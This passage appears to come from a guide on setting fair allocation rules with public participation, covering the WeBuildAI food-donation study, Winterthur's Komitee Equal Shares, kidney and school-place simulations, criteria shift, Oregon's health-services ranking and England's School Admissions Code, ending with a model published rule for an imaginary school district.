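5. Finally, they saw how both models handled 50 new pairs, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better.

Ten of the 15 chose the software's model and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 people with full results, the software's models predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. One recipient preferred his handwritten rule even though it was less accurate (76% versus 90%), because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. The method also affected what people said they valued. One staff member stressed travel time when she compared pairs, but poverty and income when she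 wrote a rule.

For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. (X, Y and Z would tie under this rule, with 2 points each.) The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and most donors agreed that donors should count least. Because there were only three staff members, each had about five times the voting power of a single recipient. The software then showed the top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who made the final choice.

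Lee and colleagues tested the system by rerunning 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Staff decisions | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

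Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so the more equal spread is weak evidence about the participants' judgement. The shift towards poorer areas is stronger evidence, because random choice would not have produced it. These results come from a simulation, and Lee and colleagues left real-world use for later work.

Participants said they trusted the system more because they had helped build it. However, the top twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven people asked to see those first choices too. This is the X, Y and Z problem in practice. One volunteer found that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less.

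### What researchers have learned since

Later work has raised doubts about whether a model can stand in for a person. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, four of the 20 people changed their minds as they talked and six were unsure of their answers. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and a lot of human oversight. The models that WeBuildAI's software learned add up weighted factors, so they can't express a threshold, although the handwritten rules, which often worked in steps, could. The learned models also can't make one factor, such as poverty, count for more when another, such as food access, is bad. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) traces this objection to a 1988 article by the philosopher Kagan, "The Additive Fallacy". Lee and colleagues tried more complicated models, including decision trees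 and neural networks, but the simple ones predicted people's choices best. This may be because each person gave only about 50 answers, rather than because people think in such a simple way.

The choice of voting rule seems to have made little difference in the food study, because the participants broadly agreed. Baharav and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that averages, a form of median, and Borda voting were almost equally proportional. The methods differed more when they kept only the two factors on which people disagreed most. On their measure, where 1 means that the worst-treated person gets exactly their share of agreement, the median scored 0.7, Borda 1.7, the average 1.9 and the average of angles 2.8. A version of Borda that reduces people's voting power each time they get their way scored 5.7. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023)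 had already suggested letting individual models vote under proportional rules of this kind.

That extra fairness would make a school district's rule harder to understand. A parent can work out a child's score by hand from a published set of fixed weights, but not from 23 models whose voting power changes from case to case.

Researchers also disagree about the risk of manipulation. Lee and colleagues thought it "virtually impossible" for anyone to gain by training a model dishonestly, since the same model votes on many unpredictable cases. Feffer and colleagues point out that Borda voting does not necessarily prevent strategic answers. In the charity's case, a staff member with 15 of the 100 votes would have had the most to gain from answering strategically.

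The data are still in use in 2026, but they are not public. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses 19 participants' answers, which required permission from Lee and colleagues. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how well the models represent the people on whose behalf they voted.

### Komitee Equal Shares

A foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur gives a committee of randomly invited residents about CHF 400,000 a year for cultural projects. In 2024 the committee allocated half of the money by applying a formula to members' individual votes and the other half by group discussion. The groups never discussed the most popular proposals, because the vote had already funded them. Some members also didn't know whether to follow their own taste or judge on the city's behalf.

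Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, describe the replacement, which they helped to design. Organisers invited 250 residents, 42 accepted and 38 stayed. They agreed on eight criteria, and each member divided 15 points among them online, which produced these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning | 19% |
| Community and connection | 18% |
| Public space and accessibility | 15% |
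| Emotional impact | 13% |
| Support for newcomers | 11% |
| Audience creativity | 10% |
| Nature and environment | 9% |
| Tradition and history | 6% |

Members also chose what share of the money should follow group judgements, with the rest following individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, with a mean of 49.5% and a median of 50%, so they settled on an even split.

The formula then gives everyone a virtual budget:

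Each member's budget = (1 − r) × B / n

Each criterion's budget = r × B × w

Here B is the total of CHF 380,000, r is the group share of 0.5, n is the number of members voting, and w is the criterion's weight. With 36 members at the decision day, each had about CHF 5,300. The criterion "curiosity and learning" had about CHF 36,000, and "tradition and history" had about CHF 11,000. Groups of members discussed the projects under one criterion at a time and gave out that criterion's points. Later that day, each member spread 20 points over at least three projects.

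The software treats these points as offers of money. A project can be funded if the offers for it cover its cost. The software funds the one with the largest total offer, charges its backers in proportion to their offers, and repeats the process with the money they have left. For example, suppose a project costs CHF 3,000, and the offers for it are CHF 3,600 from a criterion and CHF 1,200 from several members together. The software charges the criterion CHF 2,250 and the members CHF 750. Everyone gets a receipt showing where their budget went.

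This limits exaggeration, because a member who puts most of their points on one project can still spend only their own CHF 5,300. It also protects minorities. In a composite score, a criterion with a weight of 6% would rarely change who wins, but here tradition had CHF 11,000 that supporters of other criteria couldn't spend.

The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals for CHF 378,901. Yang and Scheurer calculated that funding the top scorers until the money ran out would have supported 35 projects using individual votes alone, or 33 using group points alone. They report that the funded projects scored a total of 86 for fulfilling the eight criteria, against 71 and 68.5 for the alternatives, but this total rises with the number of projects, and all three sets average about 2 points per project. So the formula funded more projects without choosing ones that fitted the criteria better.

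Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their chance to take part. Fewer understood the method, and one found the final results hard to follow. Another thought individual voices got "somewhat lost" beside the criteria. The committee was older and better educated than Winterthur's population, and only three members were under 31. Reweighting would have made those three represent all of the city's young adults.

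Seeing the group results seems to have influenced the individual votes. The odds that a member would back a project nearly tripled with each additional standard deviation of support from other groups. Some members admitted to voting tactically, and one said they ignored projects that had no chance. Yang and Scheurer suggest hiding the group results until everyone has voted in settings where independent judgement matters more.

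A school district can't copy the whole formula, because each child needs a whole seat. It could still let residents decide how to combine the panel's weights with those from the wider survey. If need gets 60 points from the panel and 40 from the survey, and residents choose to weight the two equally, need ends up with 50. The district would follow Yang and Scheurer's suggestion and collect the panel members' own weights before showing them the survey results.

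## Testing draft rules, and why criteria shift when people see the results

Once the imaginary district has combined its residents' weights into a draft rule, it still doesn't know which children would get a place. It can test the rule by simulation, which means running it on past or invented data to see who would receive what. Panels often want to change the rule when they see the results, for good reasons or bad, so the district also needs a way to handle those changes.

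### Running a draft rule on old applications

A school simulation needs the same data as the real tool: each child's ranked list of schools, address, sibling record and income status, and the number of seats at each school. An analyst removes the names and then works through four steps:

1. Run the current rule on last year's applications and compare the result with the offers the district actually made. A mismatch means that the simulation has left something out, such as places that clerks gave out by hand.
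2. Run the draft rule on the same applications. Each child keeps the same lottery number, so that luck doesn't explain any of the difference between the two rules.
3. Repeat both runs with perhaps 1,000 new sets of lottery numbers and average the results, because a single lottery can flatter either rule.
4. Count who gains and who loses.

Checking that a simulation reproduces past results is easy to skip, but the later steps depend on it. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* used records of 19,517 transplants, and tissue types from the country's bone marrow donor registry, to replay the years 2006 to 2017. The simulated length of the waiting list, number of transplants and ages of recipients were all very close to the historical figures. The study then tested dropping a separate programme for older patients. In the simulation, waiting times became less unequal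 for younger adults and overall survival improved slightly, but older patients had less access to transplants.

A simulation that accurately reproduces past results can still predict future ones poorly, because people respond to a new rule. A low-income family that never listed a popular school might list it once low-income children have priority there. The analyst can test how much this matters by assuming, for example, that a tenth of the low-income families who left the school off their lists would now put it first. If the result changes a lot, the panel should see both versions.

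Invented applicants are useful for testing cases that are rare in the records. For example, twins might apply to the same school, and one might get the last seat while the other narrowly misses it. A sibling criterion that covers only children whose brothers or sisters already attend the school would not help them. A few invented families like this can reveal a gap in a definition before it affects a real family.

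### Which results to show

Averages hide most of what a panel needs to know. Suppose a school has 100 seats and 200 applicants, who come from the north of the district, near the school, and from the south:

| Applicants | Number | Seats under current rule | Seats under draft rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, low income | 20 | 12 | 17 | +5 |
| North, other | 80 | 63 | 38 | −25 |
| South, low income | 70 | 15 | 37 | +22 |
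| South, other | 30 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The panel should see results broken down by income and area together, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a child. A table by area alone would show the south gaining 20 seats, and better-off southern parents might vote for the rule without realizing that it slightly reduces their own children's chances. A table by income alone would hide that nearly all the losses fall on one side of town.

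The size of a loss matters as well as the number of people who lose. A parent in a trial described below objected to a display that gave only the percentage of students whose journeys would get longer. She pointed out that if 8% of students travel further, an extra 30 minutes each is a big impact, while five minutes may not be. With school places, the size of the loss depends on where refused children end up. Being placed at another school a few streets away is a much smaller loss than being sent across the district.

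The district should choose which results to report before it runs any tests. Otherwise, whoever prepares the slides can pick the figures that favour one rule, and a harm that nobody thought to measure will not appear.

### Does a new weight change anything?

Panels can spend an evening arguing over a few points of weight that make no difference to anyone. To check whether a change in weight matters, a panel can move one weight in small steps, rerun the rule each time and count the children whose result changes.

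The earlier points score gave 30 points for a sibling, and moving ten points from distance to siblings gave B's seat to A. Trying every value in between shows that A takes the seat as soon as more than 2.5 points have moved. A and C then keep the seats however many more points move, so for these four children, a panel choosing between 35 and 50 points for a sibling would get the same result either way. A real school has many more applicants near the cut-off, so the result would change at more values.

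The same test works for priorities. Researchers used it to show that Boston's walk-zone priority had almost no effect, which the district could have found out 13 years earlier.

If a change does have an effect, the panel has to judge whether the effect is large enough to justify the change. For example, a new weight might reliably give low-income children one more seat out of 100, averaged over 1,000 simulated lotteries. The simulation can't show whether that seat is worth a more complicated rule.

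### Comparing thousands of kidney policies

Reform can stall when there is no way to test proposed rules. De Ferrante and Laguna Goya (2025), in *The ETKidney simulator*, report that the main rules for allocating kidneys in Eurotransplant, which coordinates organ exchange between several European countries, have changed little since 1996 and 1999. Eurotransplant's advisers had identified improvements, but it had no tool for measuring the effects of a change. The new simulator follows the actual rules, including the system that balances the number of kidneys each country sends and receives.

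The US simulator took more than six hours to simulate one year of kidney allocation. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, describe a new algorithm that runs the same model in about 15 seconds. They used it to simulate 50,000 policies. Running these one after another on a single computer would take about nine days, compared with about 34 years at the old speed.

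A committee using a slow simulator agrees on a few sets of weights, waits for the results and adjusts. A fast simulator lets software search for the policies that do best on several objectives at once, such as saving more years of life and giving patients more equal access. The committee then only has to choose among the policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Pivo and colleagues highlighted four policies that balance the objectives differently, and built a website where members of the American kidney committee could explore the results and run their own searches.

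Choosing outcomes before weights, as the kidney committee did, can be a better way to set weights, because people can judge "two more years on dialysis for this group" more easily than "12 points for distance". Most of the judgement that used to go into setting weights then goes into choosing objectives, so patients or parents who join only when the committee is comparing finished policies will have missed that choice.

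### BoundarEase

Residents also need to be able to understand the results. For *BoundarEase*, Overney, Moe and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem with an American school district of nearly 150,000 students. Four high schools in one part of the district were becoming overcrowded, so the area was getting a new one, and staff had to redraw the attendance boundaries for about 10,000 families. Over 15 months, staff published 18 proposals and received around 10,000 pieces of feedback. The school board had four priorities: a mix of family incomes at each school, short journeys, schools that are neither too full nor too empty, and keeping classmates together as they move up to the next school.

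The researchers first interviewed 16 parents who were going through this process. Parents described long slide presentations, an interactive map that eight of them found difficult, and surveys that one called a "black box". The researchers then built a website that works like this:

1. A parent puts the four priorities in order and enters a home address.
2. Software draws boundaries that fit that order.
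3. The parent sees a map and the effects on their own family and on the region, arranged under the four priorities.
4. The parent gives the proposal one to five stars and writes a comment, and can insert any of the statistics with a click.
5. The parent reads a short statement from an imaginary student whom this order of priorities would harm, written by the language model GPT-3.5, and may then revise the rating.

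Twelve parents tried it in one-to-one video interviews. All 12 thought it explained the effects on their own and other families more clearly than the district had, and 11 said the same about how the boundaries related to the four priorities. Eight liked seeing another point of view, although one thought people would ignore it and another worried it could sway impressionable readers. Six found the chart of how full each school would be confusing or of little value.

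The results on clarity are encouraging, but the trial was small and had no comparison group. Parents compared the new website with their memories of an exhausting year while talking to the people who had built it. Nine had been heavily involved in the rezoning and eight lived in better-off areas, so the trial is weak evidence about parents who knew nothing of the process. Overney and colleagues also found that the website did little to make parents consider how their own preferences might lead to bad results for others.

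The software converted each parent's ranking into weights of 0.64 for the top priority, then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The simple ranking formula described earlier would have given 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Eleven of the 12 parents ranked school capacity third or fourth, so it received a weight of 0.09 or 0.03, although overcrowding was the reason for redrawing the boundaries. A district using such a tool should tell parents which formula it uses, and probably make capacity a fixed limit instead of a preference.

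Parents also noticed that they were each looking at a different map. One said everyone needed to see the same information to weigh in on a change. Another suggested that the district instead survey families about their priorities, publish one proposal based on the answers, and then ask everyone to comment on it.

### Criteria shift

A parent in the same trial complained that the district's staff "kept moving where the line was for utilization". She was describing criteria shift, which happens when the criteria, their meanings or their weights change between the start of a process and the decision.

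A similar term, "criteria drift", comes from software development. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined it in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine professionals grade a language model's output as good or bad. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading helped them work out their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before seeing the outputs.

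Criteria drift is one honest kind of change, in which people revise their criteria because they learn from judging cases. Criteria in a public process can also shift because people answer inconsistently, listen to each other, dislike a result or want somebody to win, or because staff quietly redefine a term. A district needs to know which of these has happened, because it should accept some shifts and resist others.

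### Unstable answers

Some shifts are only noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of the two experiments, 52 participants answered enough questions to be included.

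The 52 participants almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs, but on the three contested pairs they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five were perfectly consistent. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. When shown a window to confirm each choice, participants went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and were least consistent when the two patients had similar claims by the participants' own standards.

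Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer factors, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

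All of these people were judging strangers in a survey, and parents deciding about their own schools may change their answers less often. But even a few changed answers can reverse a close vote. Suppose a panel of 20 votes 11 to 9 to put siblings ahead of distance, and each member has a 13% chance of switching in a second vote. There is then about a 20% chance that distance wins the second vote and a 23% chance of a tie. The district should treat a result like this as a tie, and could give the two criteria equal weight or leave the choice to a larger survey.

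### Learning from cases and from other people

Other changes last longer and have reasons behind them. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research projects that involved people in designing AI systems and interviewed 12 of the researchers. One interviewee had worked on a resource allocation system that learned a model from participants' choices between pairs of options. The interviewee said that modelling participants was like "trying to hit a moving target", because many ended with very different priorities from those they started with. A participant might begin by caring only about getting resources near their own home, then start to wonder, while comparing pairs, whether poverty and income should count.

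This is one researcher's recollection of one project, but few projects could have detected such a change. Of the 68 projects in the review that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 involved them only once. Someone surveyed only at the start of a process may change their mind, leaving an outdated view on record for months.

Discussion can change what people take a criterion to mean, as well as how much weight they give it. In Street Review, one of the Montréal projects behind *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, 12 residents in three focus groups rated photographs of streets on accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They rated the photographs alone, discussed them, then agreed on a group rating. In several cases discussion led people to reinterpret a criterion, notice different details or revise their earlier ratings, so the group's rating was not simply the average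 of its members' ratings.

In a school district, a parent who can drive may hear another describe walking along an unlit road and decide that "distance" should mean how safe the route is. That parent has learned something, but a quiet parent may also change an answer by giving way to a confident one, and an observer may not be able to tell the difference. The organisers of Street Review kept both individual and group ratings so they could compare them, along with people's reasons and remaining disagreements. A district can also ask for private answers again after the discussion.

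### Reacting to results

Oregon's ranking of health services is a well-documented example of a public body rewriting its criteria after seeing what they produced. In 1989 the state legislature created a commission to rank medical services by importance, so that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, could cover more residents by limiting the services it covered. According to *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries, the commission held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey. The commission used the findings to build a quality-of-life scale, then ranked treatments by their cost relative to their benefit.

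Ranking treatments by cost per healthy year can produce results that almost nobody would defend. Suppose a $50 treatment for a minor complaint adds the equivalent of 0.05 years of good health, so it costs $1,000 per healthy year. A $20,000 operation that saves a patient's life and adds ten healthy years costs $2,000 per healthy year, so it ranks below the minor treatment.

The first list caused a public outcry when it came out in 1990, and the commission abandoned the method. Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* calls the first results "unsatisfactory". The commission then ranked broad categories, such as maternity and newborn care, using public input and its own judgement. Within each category it ranked treatments by their effect on health and how well they worked, and used cost, which had been a central part of the formula, only to break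 ties.

The change seems to have been mostly legitimate. The commission made it before the list affected any patient, and could explain the new method as a general principle. The first result had shown, as the meetings had not, that residents did not want small benefits to outrank large ones just because they were cheap. But the commissioners now relied more on their own judgement, and they knew which treatments had caused the outcry. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a category ranked high on principle or because its supporters had protested.

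Oregon handled a later change more carefully. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* describes how a task force checked a proposed change of emphasis against the plan's founding principles, the values people had expressed in four sets of public forums since 1990, and regular public surveys. It found support in all three, and the commission began work on a new method in December 2005. Much of the evidence came from people who had spoken before anyone proposed the change. The state kept the list for more than 30 years after its launch in 1994, but the federal government has given the Oregon Health Authority until 1 January 2027 to phase out the waiver that allows it.

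### Reinterpretation by staff

A criterion can keep its name and weight while staff change what it means. The parent who complained about the moving line was talking about how full a school could be. The district in the BoundarEase study had benchmarks of 100% and 130% of capacity. A school with 1,000 places and 1,150 students is too full by the lower benchmark and acceptable by the higher one, so switching benchmarks could reverse a decision about hundreds of families. Another parent said there had been "a huge ordeal" over family income because the district wasn't following any set criteria.

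This evidence comes from parents who already distrusted the district, and staff may have had good reasons for changing the definition, such as new enrolment forecasts or a building gaining or losing temporary classrooms. But even an honest redefinition makes earlier feedback hard to use, as happened when the organisers of the American kidney exercise reworded one option.

Staff can simulate the effect of a redefinition by running the old and new definitions on the same applications, then publish the number of children whose results change. If the number is close to zero, a note in the record is enough. Otherwise, the panel should decide which definition to use.

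### Changing the criteria to favour somebody

People can also choose criteria to fit a result they already want. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. Some applicants had street experience and others had formal education. Participants tended to treat whichever credentials the male applicant had as the ones the job required, though they did not describe the men as better qualified on either count. In another experiment, participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

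Participants in experiments like these may not realise that they are shifting their criteria, which makes the finding more worrying for a school panel. A member who sees that the draft rule shuts out her own neighbourhood may sincerely come to believe that distance matters more than she had thought. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants favoured the gender that people associate with each job, choosing men for police chief and women for a professorship in women's studies. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that loyalty to a neighbourhood works in the same way.

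Oregon guarded against this by separating two decisions. The commission ranked the services, and the legislature decided how much of the list to fund but could not change the order. The former governor John Kitzhaber, in *The Oregon Health Plan*, describes this as a "firewall" between ranking treatments and allocating money. A lobby that wanted one treatment covered could not get it moved up the list by persuading legislators. A school district could do the same by letting the panel rank the priorities and the board decide the number of seats, with neither able to change the other's decision.

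### Should a district let criteria change?

The case for allowing changes is that people can't judge a rule well until they have seen what it does. Shankar and colleagues' participants discovered criteria by grading. Oregon would have adopted a ranking that its own commission thought unsatisfactory if it had kept its first formula. A district that refuses to change anything after the first workshop will miss cases like the twins, which people don't think of in the abstract.

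One reason to keep criteria fixed is fairness to people who relied on them. A family may rent a flat near a school because the district has said that distance counts. Late changes also give more power to people who are still paying attention. In the BoundarEase district, one parent said that certain communities had submitted feedback "over and over to skew the data". Less active parents, who had little time for meetings, would have found it much harder to respond to each new version. Repeated changes also wear people out and reduce their trust in the district.

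Timing resolves most of this conflict. While a district is testing rules on old or invented applications, a change does little harm and may improve the rule, so the district should accept changes that come with a reason. Once families are applying, a change can take a place from a particular child, and the people proposing it may know which one. The district should therefore settle the criteria by the freeze, the published date after which they can change only by a stated procedure. The strongest objection to a freeze is that serious faults may be found later. The district can correct many of these in the following year's rule and use the stated procedure for those that can't wait.

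Two or three rounds of testing are probably enough. The BoundarEase district went through 18 proposals in 15 months, and parents said they had too little time to digest each one.

### Telling learning from noise and favouritism

The district still has to judge each proposed change before the freeze. Several tests help, and all need preparation before the panel sees any results.

Before seeing any results, each member writes down how they rank the criteria, the reason for each, and a result that would change their mind. Suppose a member writes that distance matters because young children have to cross a highway. If the simulation then shows that nearly all the children who benefit from the distance criterion live on the school's side of the highway, the member can drop it without contradicting the original reason. A member who drops it for an entirely new reason should have to explain why.

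The first set of results replaces area names with randomly assigned letters but still shows incomes and journey times, so the panel can spot harm to poorer families without knowing which neighbourhood is which. Members write down their decision before they see the real names. This works less well in a small district, where anyone could recognise the area beside the railway.

The panel answers the same few cases three times, before seeing the results, after the discussion and at the end, with the details in a different order each time. Two of the cases should be easy. Ten sessions would be too many, since only 29 of the 82 people who joined Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment finished every question.

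The analyst runs the proposed change on data from another year or school, where different families gain. This shows whether members support the change on principle or only when it helps one area, such as the north of the district.

In a survey of several hundred families, the district can show the simulation results to a random half and ask everyone the same questions before and afterward. If both halves change their answers by the same amount, something other than the results has changed their minds. A panel of 20 is too small for this comparison.

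| What the district observes | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| People change their answers even to the easy cases | Confusing wording or tired participants | Fix the wording and ask again |
| Answers to close cases change in both directions | Unstable answers | Average the rounds, or treat the criteria as equal |
| Most people move the same way, in private too, for reasons they can state | Learning | Adopt the change and publish the reasons |
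| Public votes move but private answers do not | Pressure from the group | Use the private answers |
| Results change although nobody voted for a new rule | Reinterpretation by staff | Publish the effect and let the panel choose the definition |
| Support disappears when different families gain | Favouritism | Keep the recorded criteria |

Counting the changes in each direction is particularly useful. If a panel of 20 starts evenly split and six members, picked at random, change their votes, there is about a 1% chance that all six will switch the same way. Unstable answers would usually produce three changes each way, or four one way and two the other.

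None of these tests can expose a member who has a selfish motive and a convincing explanation, and they can also make honest people look suspicious. A mother who asks for bus routes to count after seeing that her area loses may be acting for her own child, but she may also be right that a school two miles away is out of reach without a bus. The district can check the bus timetable whatever her motive, and if she is right, the change will help other families with the same problem.

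## Fixing the criteria and publishing them

Tests for favouritism help only if everyone knows when the criteria stop changing. The imaginary district can announce its whole calendar before the first meeting:

1. The panel agrees on principles before anyone sees a draft rule or its results.
2. Staff simulate the draft rule, and the panel has one period in which to revise it.
3. The school board adopts the rule, publishes it and hears objections.
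4. The rule freezes before the first family applies.
5. The district runs the frozen version and no other.
6. The panel and the board review the results on a date they chose in advance.

A principle is useful only if a draft rule could break it. "Fair access for every child" is too vague to rule anything out. Members can test a draft rule against "a low-income child should have at least as good a chance of a first choice as any other child", because a simulation can estimate both chances. If they agree on this principle before they know which neighbourhoods will gain, they have less room to shape it in favour of their own.

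Staff may need two or three rounds of tests, but the criteria should be open to change only once, for perhaps four weeks after the first full results. Panel members propose changes in writing and name the principle each one serves. Staff then simulate the revised rule to check that it does what its supporters expected. If the new results violate a principle, the panel fixes only that fault. Proposals made after the period for changes ends, even good ones, wait a year.

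The freeze has to cover everything that can change a result, including the walking map and the software settings. In Boston, the processing order affected results without being noticed. The district can also publish a hash of the frozen files, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from their contents. If anyone changes even one digit of a weight, the hash will no longer match. An outside auditor can rerun the frozen files on the real applications and check that they produce the offers families received.

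### Washington, DC's boundary study

When Washington, DC last reviewed its school boundaries, an advisory committee set guiding principles before it discussed problems and developed scenarios and recommendations. The committee had members from all eight wards and met from March 2023 to March 2024, according to the Office of the Deputy Mayor for Education's *Boundary and Student Assignment Study 2023*. The city streamed the meetings live, held three rounds of town halls and met with more than 30 school communities that a change might affect.

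The committee could only make recommendations, and its chair was the deputy mayor whose office ran the study. In June 2024 Mayor Bowser (2024) accepted the recommendations as the city's ten-year roadmap. They led to only two boundary changes and two changes to feeder patterns, which give children leaving one school a right to a place at the next. The study is a good model of an open process but weak evidence that principles hold when many families stand to lose.

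The city also learned to put end dates on temporary rights. After the previous review, in 2013–14, children could follow a brother or sister to a school that their address no longer entitled them to, with no end date. The city's school system, DCPS, withdrew that right starting in 2025–26 (DCPS, 2024). For the new boundary changes, it published the limits at the start. Younger siblings keep the right for seven years at an elementary school, two at a middle school and three at a high school. No child already enrolled had to move because of a new boundary.

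### England's School Admissions Code

In England, fixing the criteria for school admissions is a legal duty. The *School Admissions Code* (2021) binds every admission authority, meaning the council, governing body or academy trust that sets a school's admission rules. Those rules include "any device or means" of deciding who gets a place, so the Code covers software as well as decisions made by hand.

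An authority that wants to change its rules must consult for at least six weeks. Even if it changes nothing, it must consult at least once every seven years. It must seek the views of local parents and neighbouring authorities, and publish the full proposal along with the areas on which it does not want comments. Publishing those areas resembles publishing the list of open and closed decisions, but the Code does not require the authority to explain why an area is closed.

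For children starting school in September 2027, the calendar runs like this:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Authority consults | Between 1 October 2025 and 31 January 2026 |
| Authority decides the rules | By 28 February 2026 |
| Authority publishes them | By 15 March 2026 |
| Objections reach the Schools Adjudicator | By 15 May 2026 |
| Council publishes a prospectus with every local school's rules | By 12 September 2026 |
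| Applications close | 31 October 2026 (secondary), 15 January 2027 (primary) |
| Families receive offers | 1 March 2027 (secondary), 16 April 2027 (primary) |

Authorities therefore settle the rules eight months before the first applications close. Central Bedfordshire Council, for example, consulted for six weeks, from 22 October to 3 December 2025 (*Have your say*, 2025).

Once an authority has decided its rules, it can revise them only to correct a misprint or to comply with the law, the Code or a ruling by the adjudicator. Any other change needs a "major change in circumstances" and approval from the adjudicator for council-maintained schools or the education secretary for academies. An authority can, however, raise the number of places without approval.

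Some councils ask to cut the number of primary school places after applications have closed. *Warning over last-minute bids to cut primary intakes* (Dyson, 2026) reports that the adjudicator's office may refuse such requests if they would leave children without a place. Schools Week quotes the office urging authorities to ask before the closing date and, where possible, before any family applies. A district that also allows late cuts should set a second deadline, after which even a justified cut would be delayed until the following year.

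Anyone who gives a name and address can send the adjudicator an objection, and the adjudicator's decision is binding. The objector has to argue that the rules break the law or the Code, but the Code requires rules to be fair, clear and reasonable, so the grounds are broad. In *Determination* (2025), the adjudicator upheld an objection from one member of the public to Surrey County Council's rules for September 2026.

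That ruling came on 29 October 2025, two days before secondary applications closed, and the council had two months to revise its rules. Some parents may have applied under rules that were about to change. The imaginary district can avoid this by hearing objections before the freeze and opening applications only after it.

The 2021 Code was still in force in November 2026, according to the government's page for the *School admissions code* (2021), but it may soon be replaced. In April 2026 a minister said the government would consult on changes later in the year, as Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026) records. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 will let the adjudicator set a school's number of places after upholding an objection, and Schools Week expects that power to take effect alongside a new Code.

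### Votes on the rules in Flanders

English parents can comment and object, but they have no vote on the rules. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has given more formal power to local consultation platforms, which bring schools together with other local organisations to coordinate enrolment. Under earlier rules, platforms voted on joint enrolment periods, including when siblings or the children of staff could register first. An agreement needed a majority of both the education members and the whole platform, so schools could block a plan that the other members wanted.

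The platforms still allocate scarce places. *56 procent toewijzingen voor Gentse leerlingen in buitengewoon basisonderwijs* (2026), an announcement from Ghent, describes a joint procedure for special primary schools in the region, which found places for 42% of the 901 children who registered. However, organisations hold the votes, so a parent outside them has little more say than a parent in England.

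### A model record

Suppose the imaginary district's board adopts its rule on 1 October, hears objections until 31 October and freezes the rule on 1 December. Applications open on 4 January. Its published record for a school with 100 seats might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, frozen on 1 December, with the hash of the files. Earlier drafts stay online |
| Principles | Low-income children have at least as good a chance of a first choice as others. No change leaves low-income children in the south with fewer seats than they have now |
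| Criteria and weights | Low income 47 points, sibling at the school 30, distance up to 23 |
| Low income | The child qualifies for free school lunches on 15 January, according to records the district already holds |
| Sibling | A brother, sister, stepsibling or foster sibling who lives at the same address and will still attend the school in August |
| Distance | The shortest walking route on the map of 1 December. Points fall in a straight line from 23 at the pupil entrance to 0 at 3 miles |
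| Processing order | The software first fills 20 seats with the highest-scoring children who live 0.70 miles away or less, then fills the other 80 by score. The 20 seats are a minimum |
| Tie-break | One lottery number per child for all schools. Somebody from outside the district supervises the draw |
| Expected effect | Simulated seats by income and area, under the old rule and the new one |
| Reasons | Low income counts most because poorer families have fewer ways to reach another good school |
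| Dissent | Seven of the 20 panel members wanted siblings to count most, because a parent cannot be at two school gates at once |
| Who decided | The panel chose the lottery. The board adopted the panel's weights by 5 votes to 2, but cut the reserve from 25 seats to 20, because 25 would have broken the second principle |
| Objections | Any resident can object by 31 October. A reviewer from outside the district answers in writing by 30 November |
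| Changes after the freeze | Only to correct a misprint, obey a court or respond to the loss of a building, with a public notice and the reviewer's approval |
| Exceptions | The grounds, the evidence needed and the deadline for an answer |
| Review | 1 June. Residents can ask for a change to next year's rule until 1 May |

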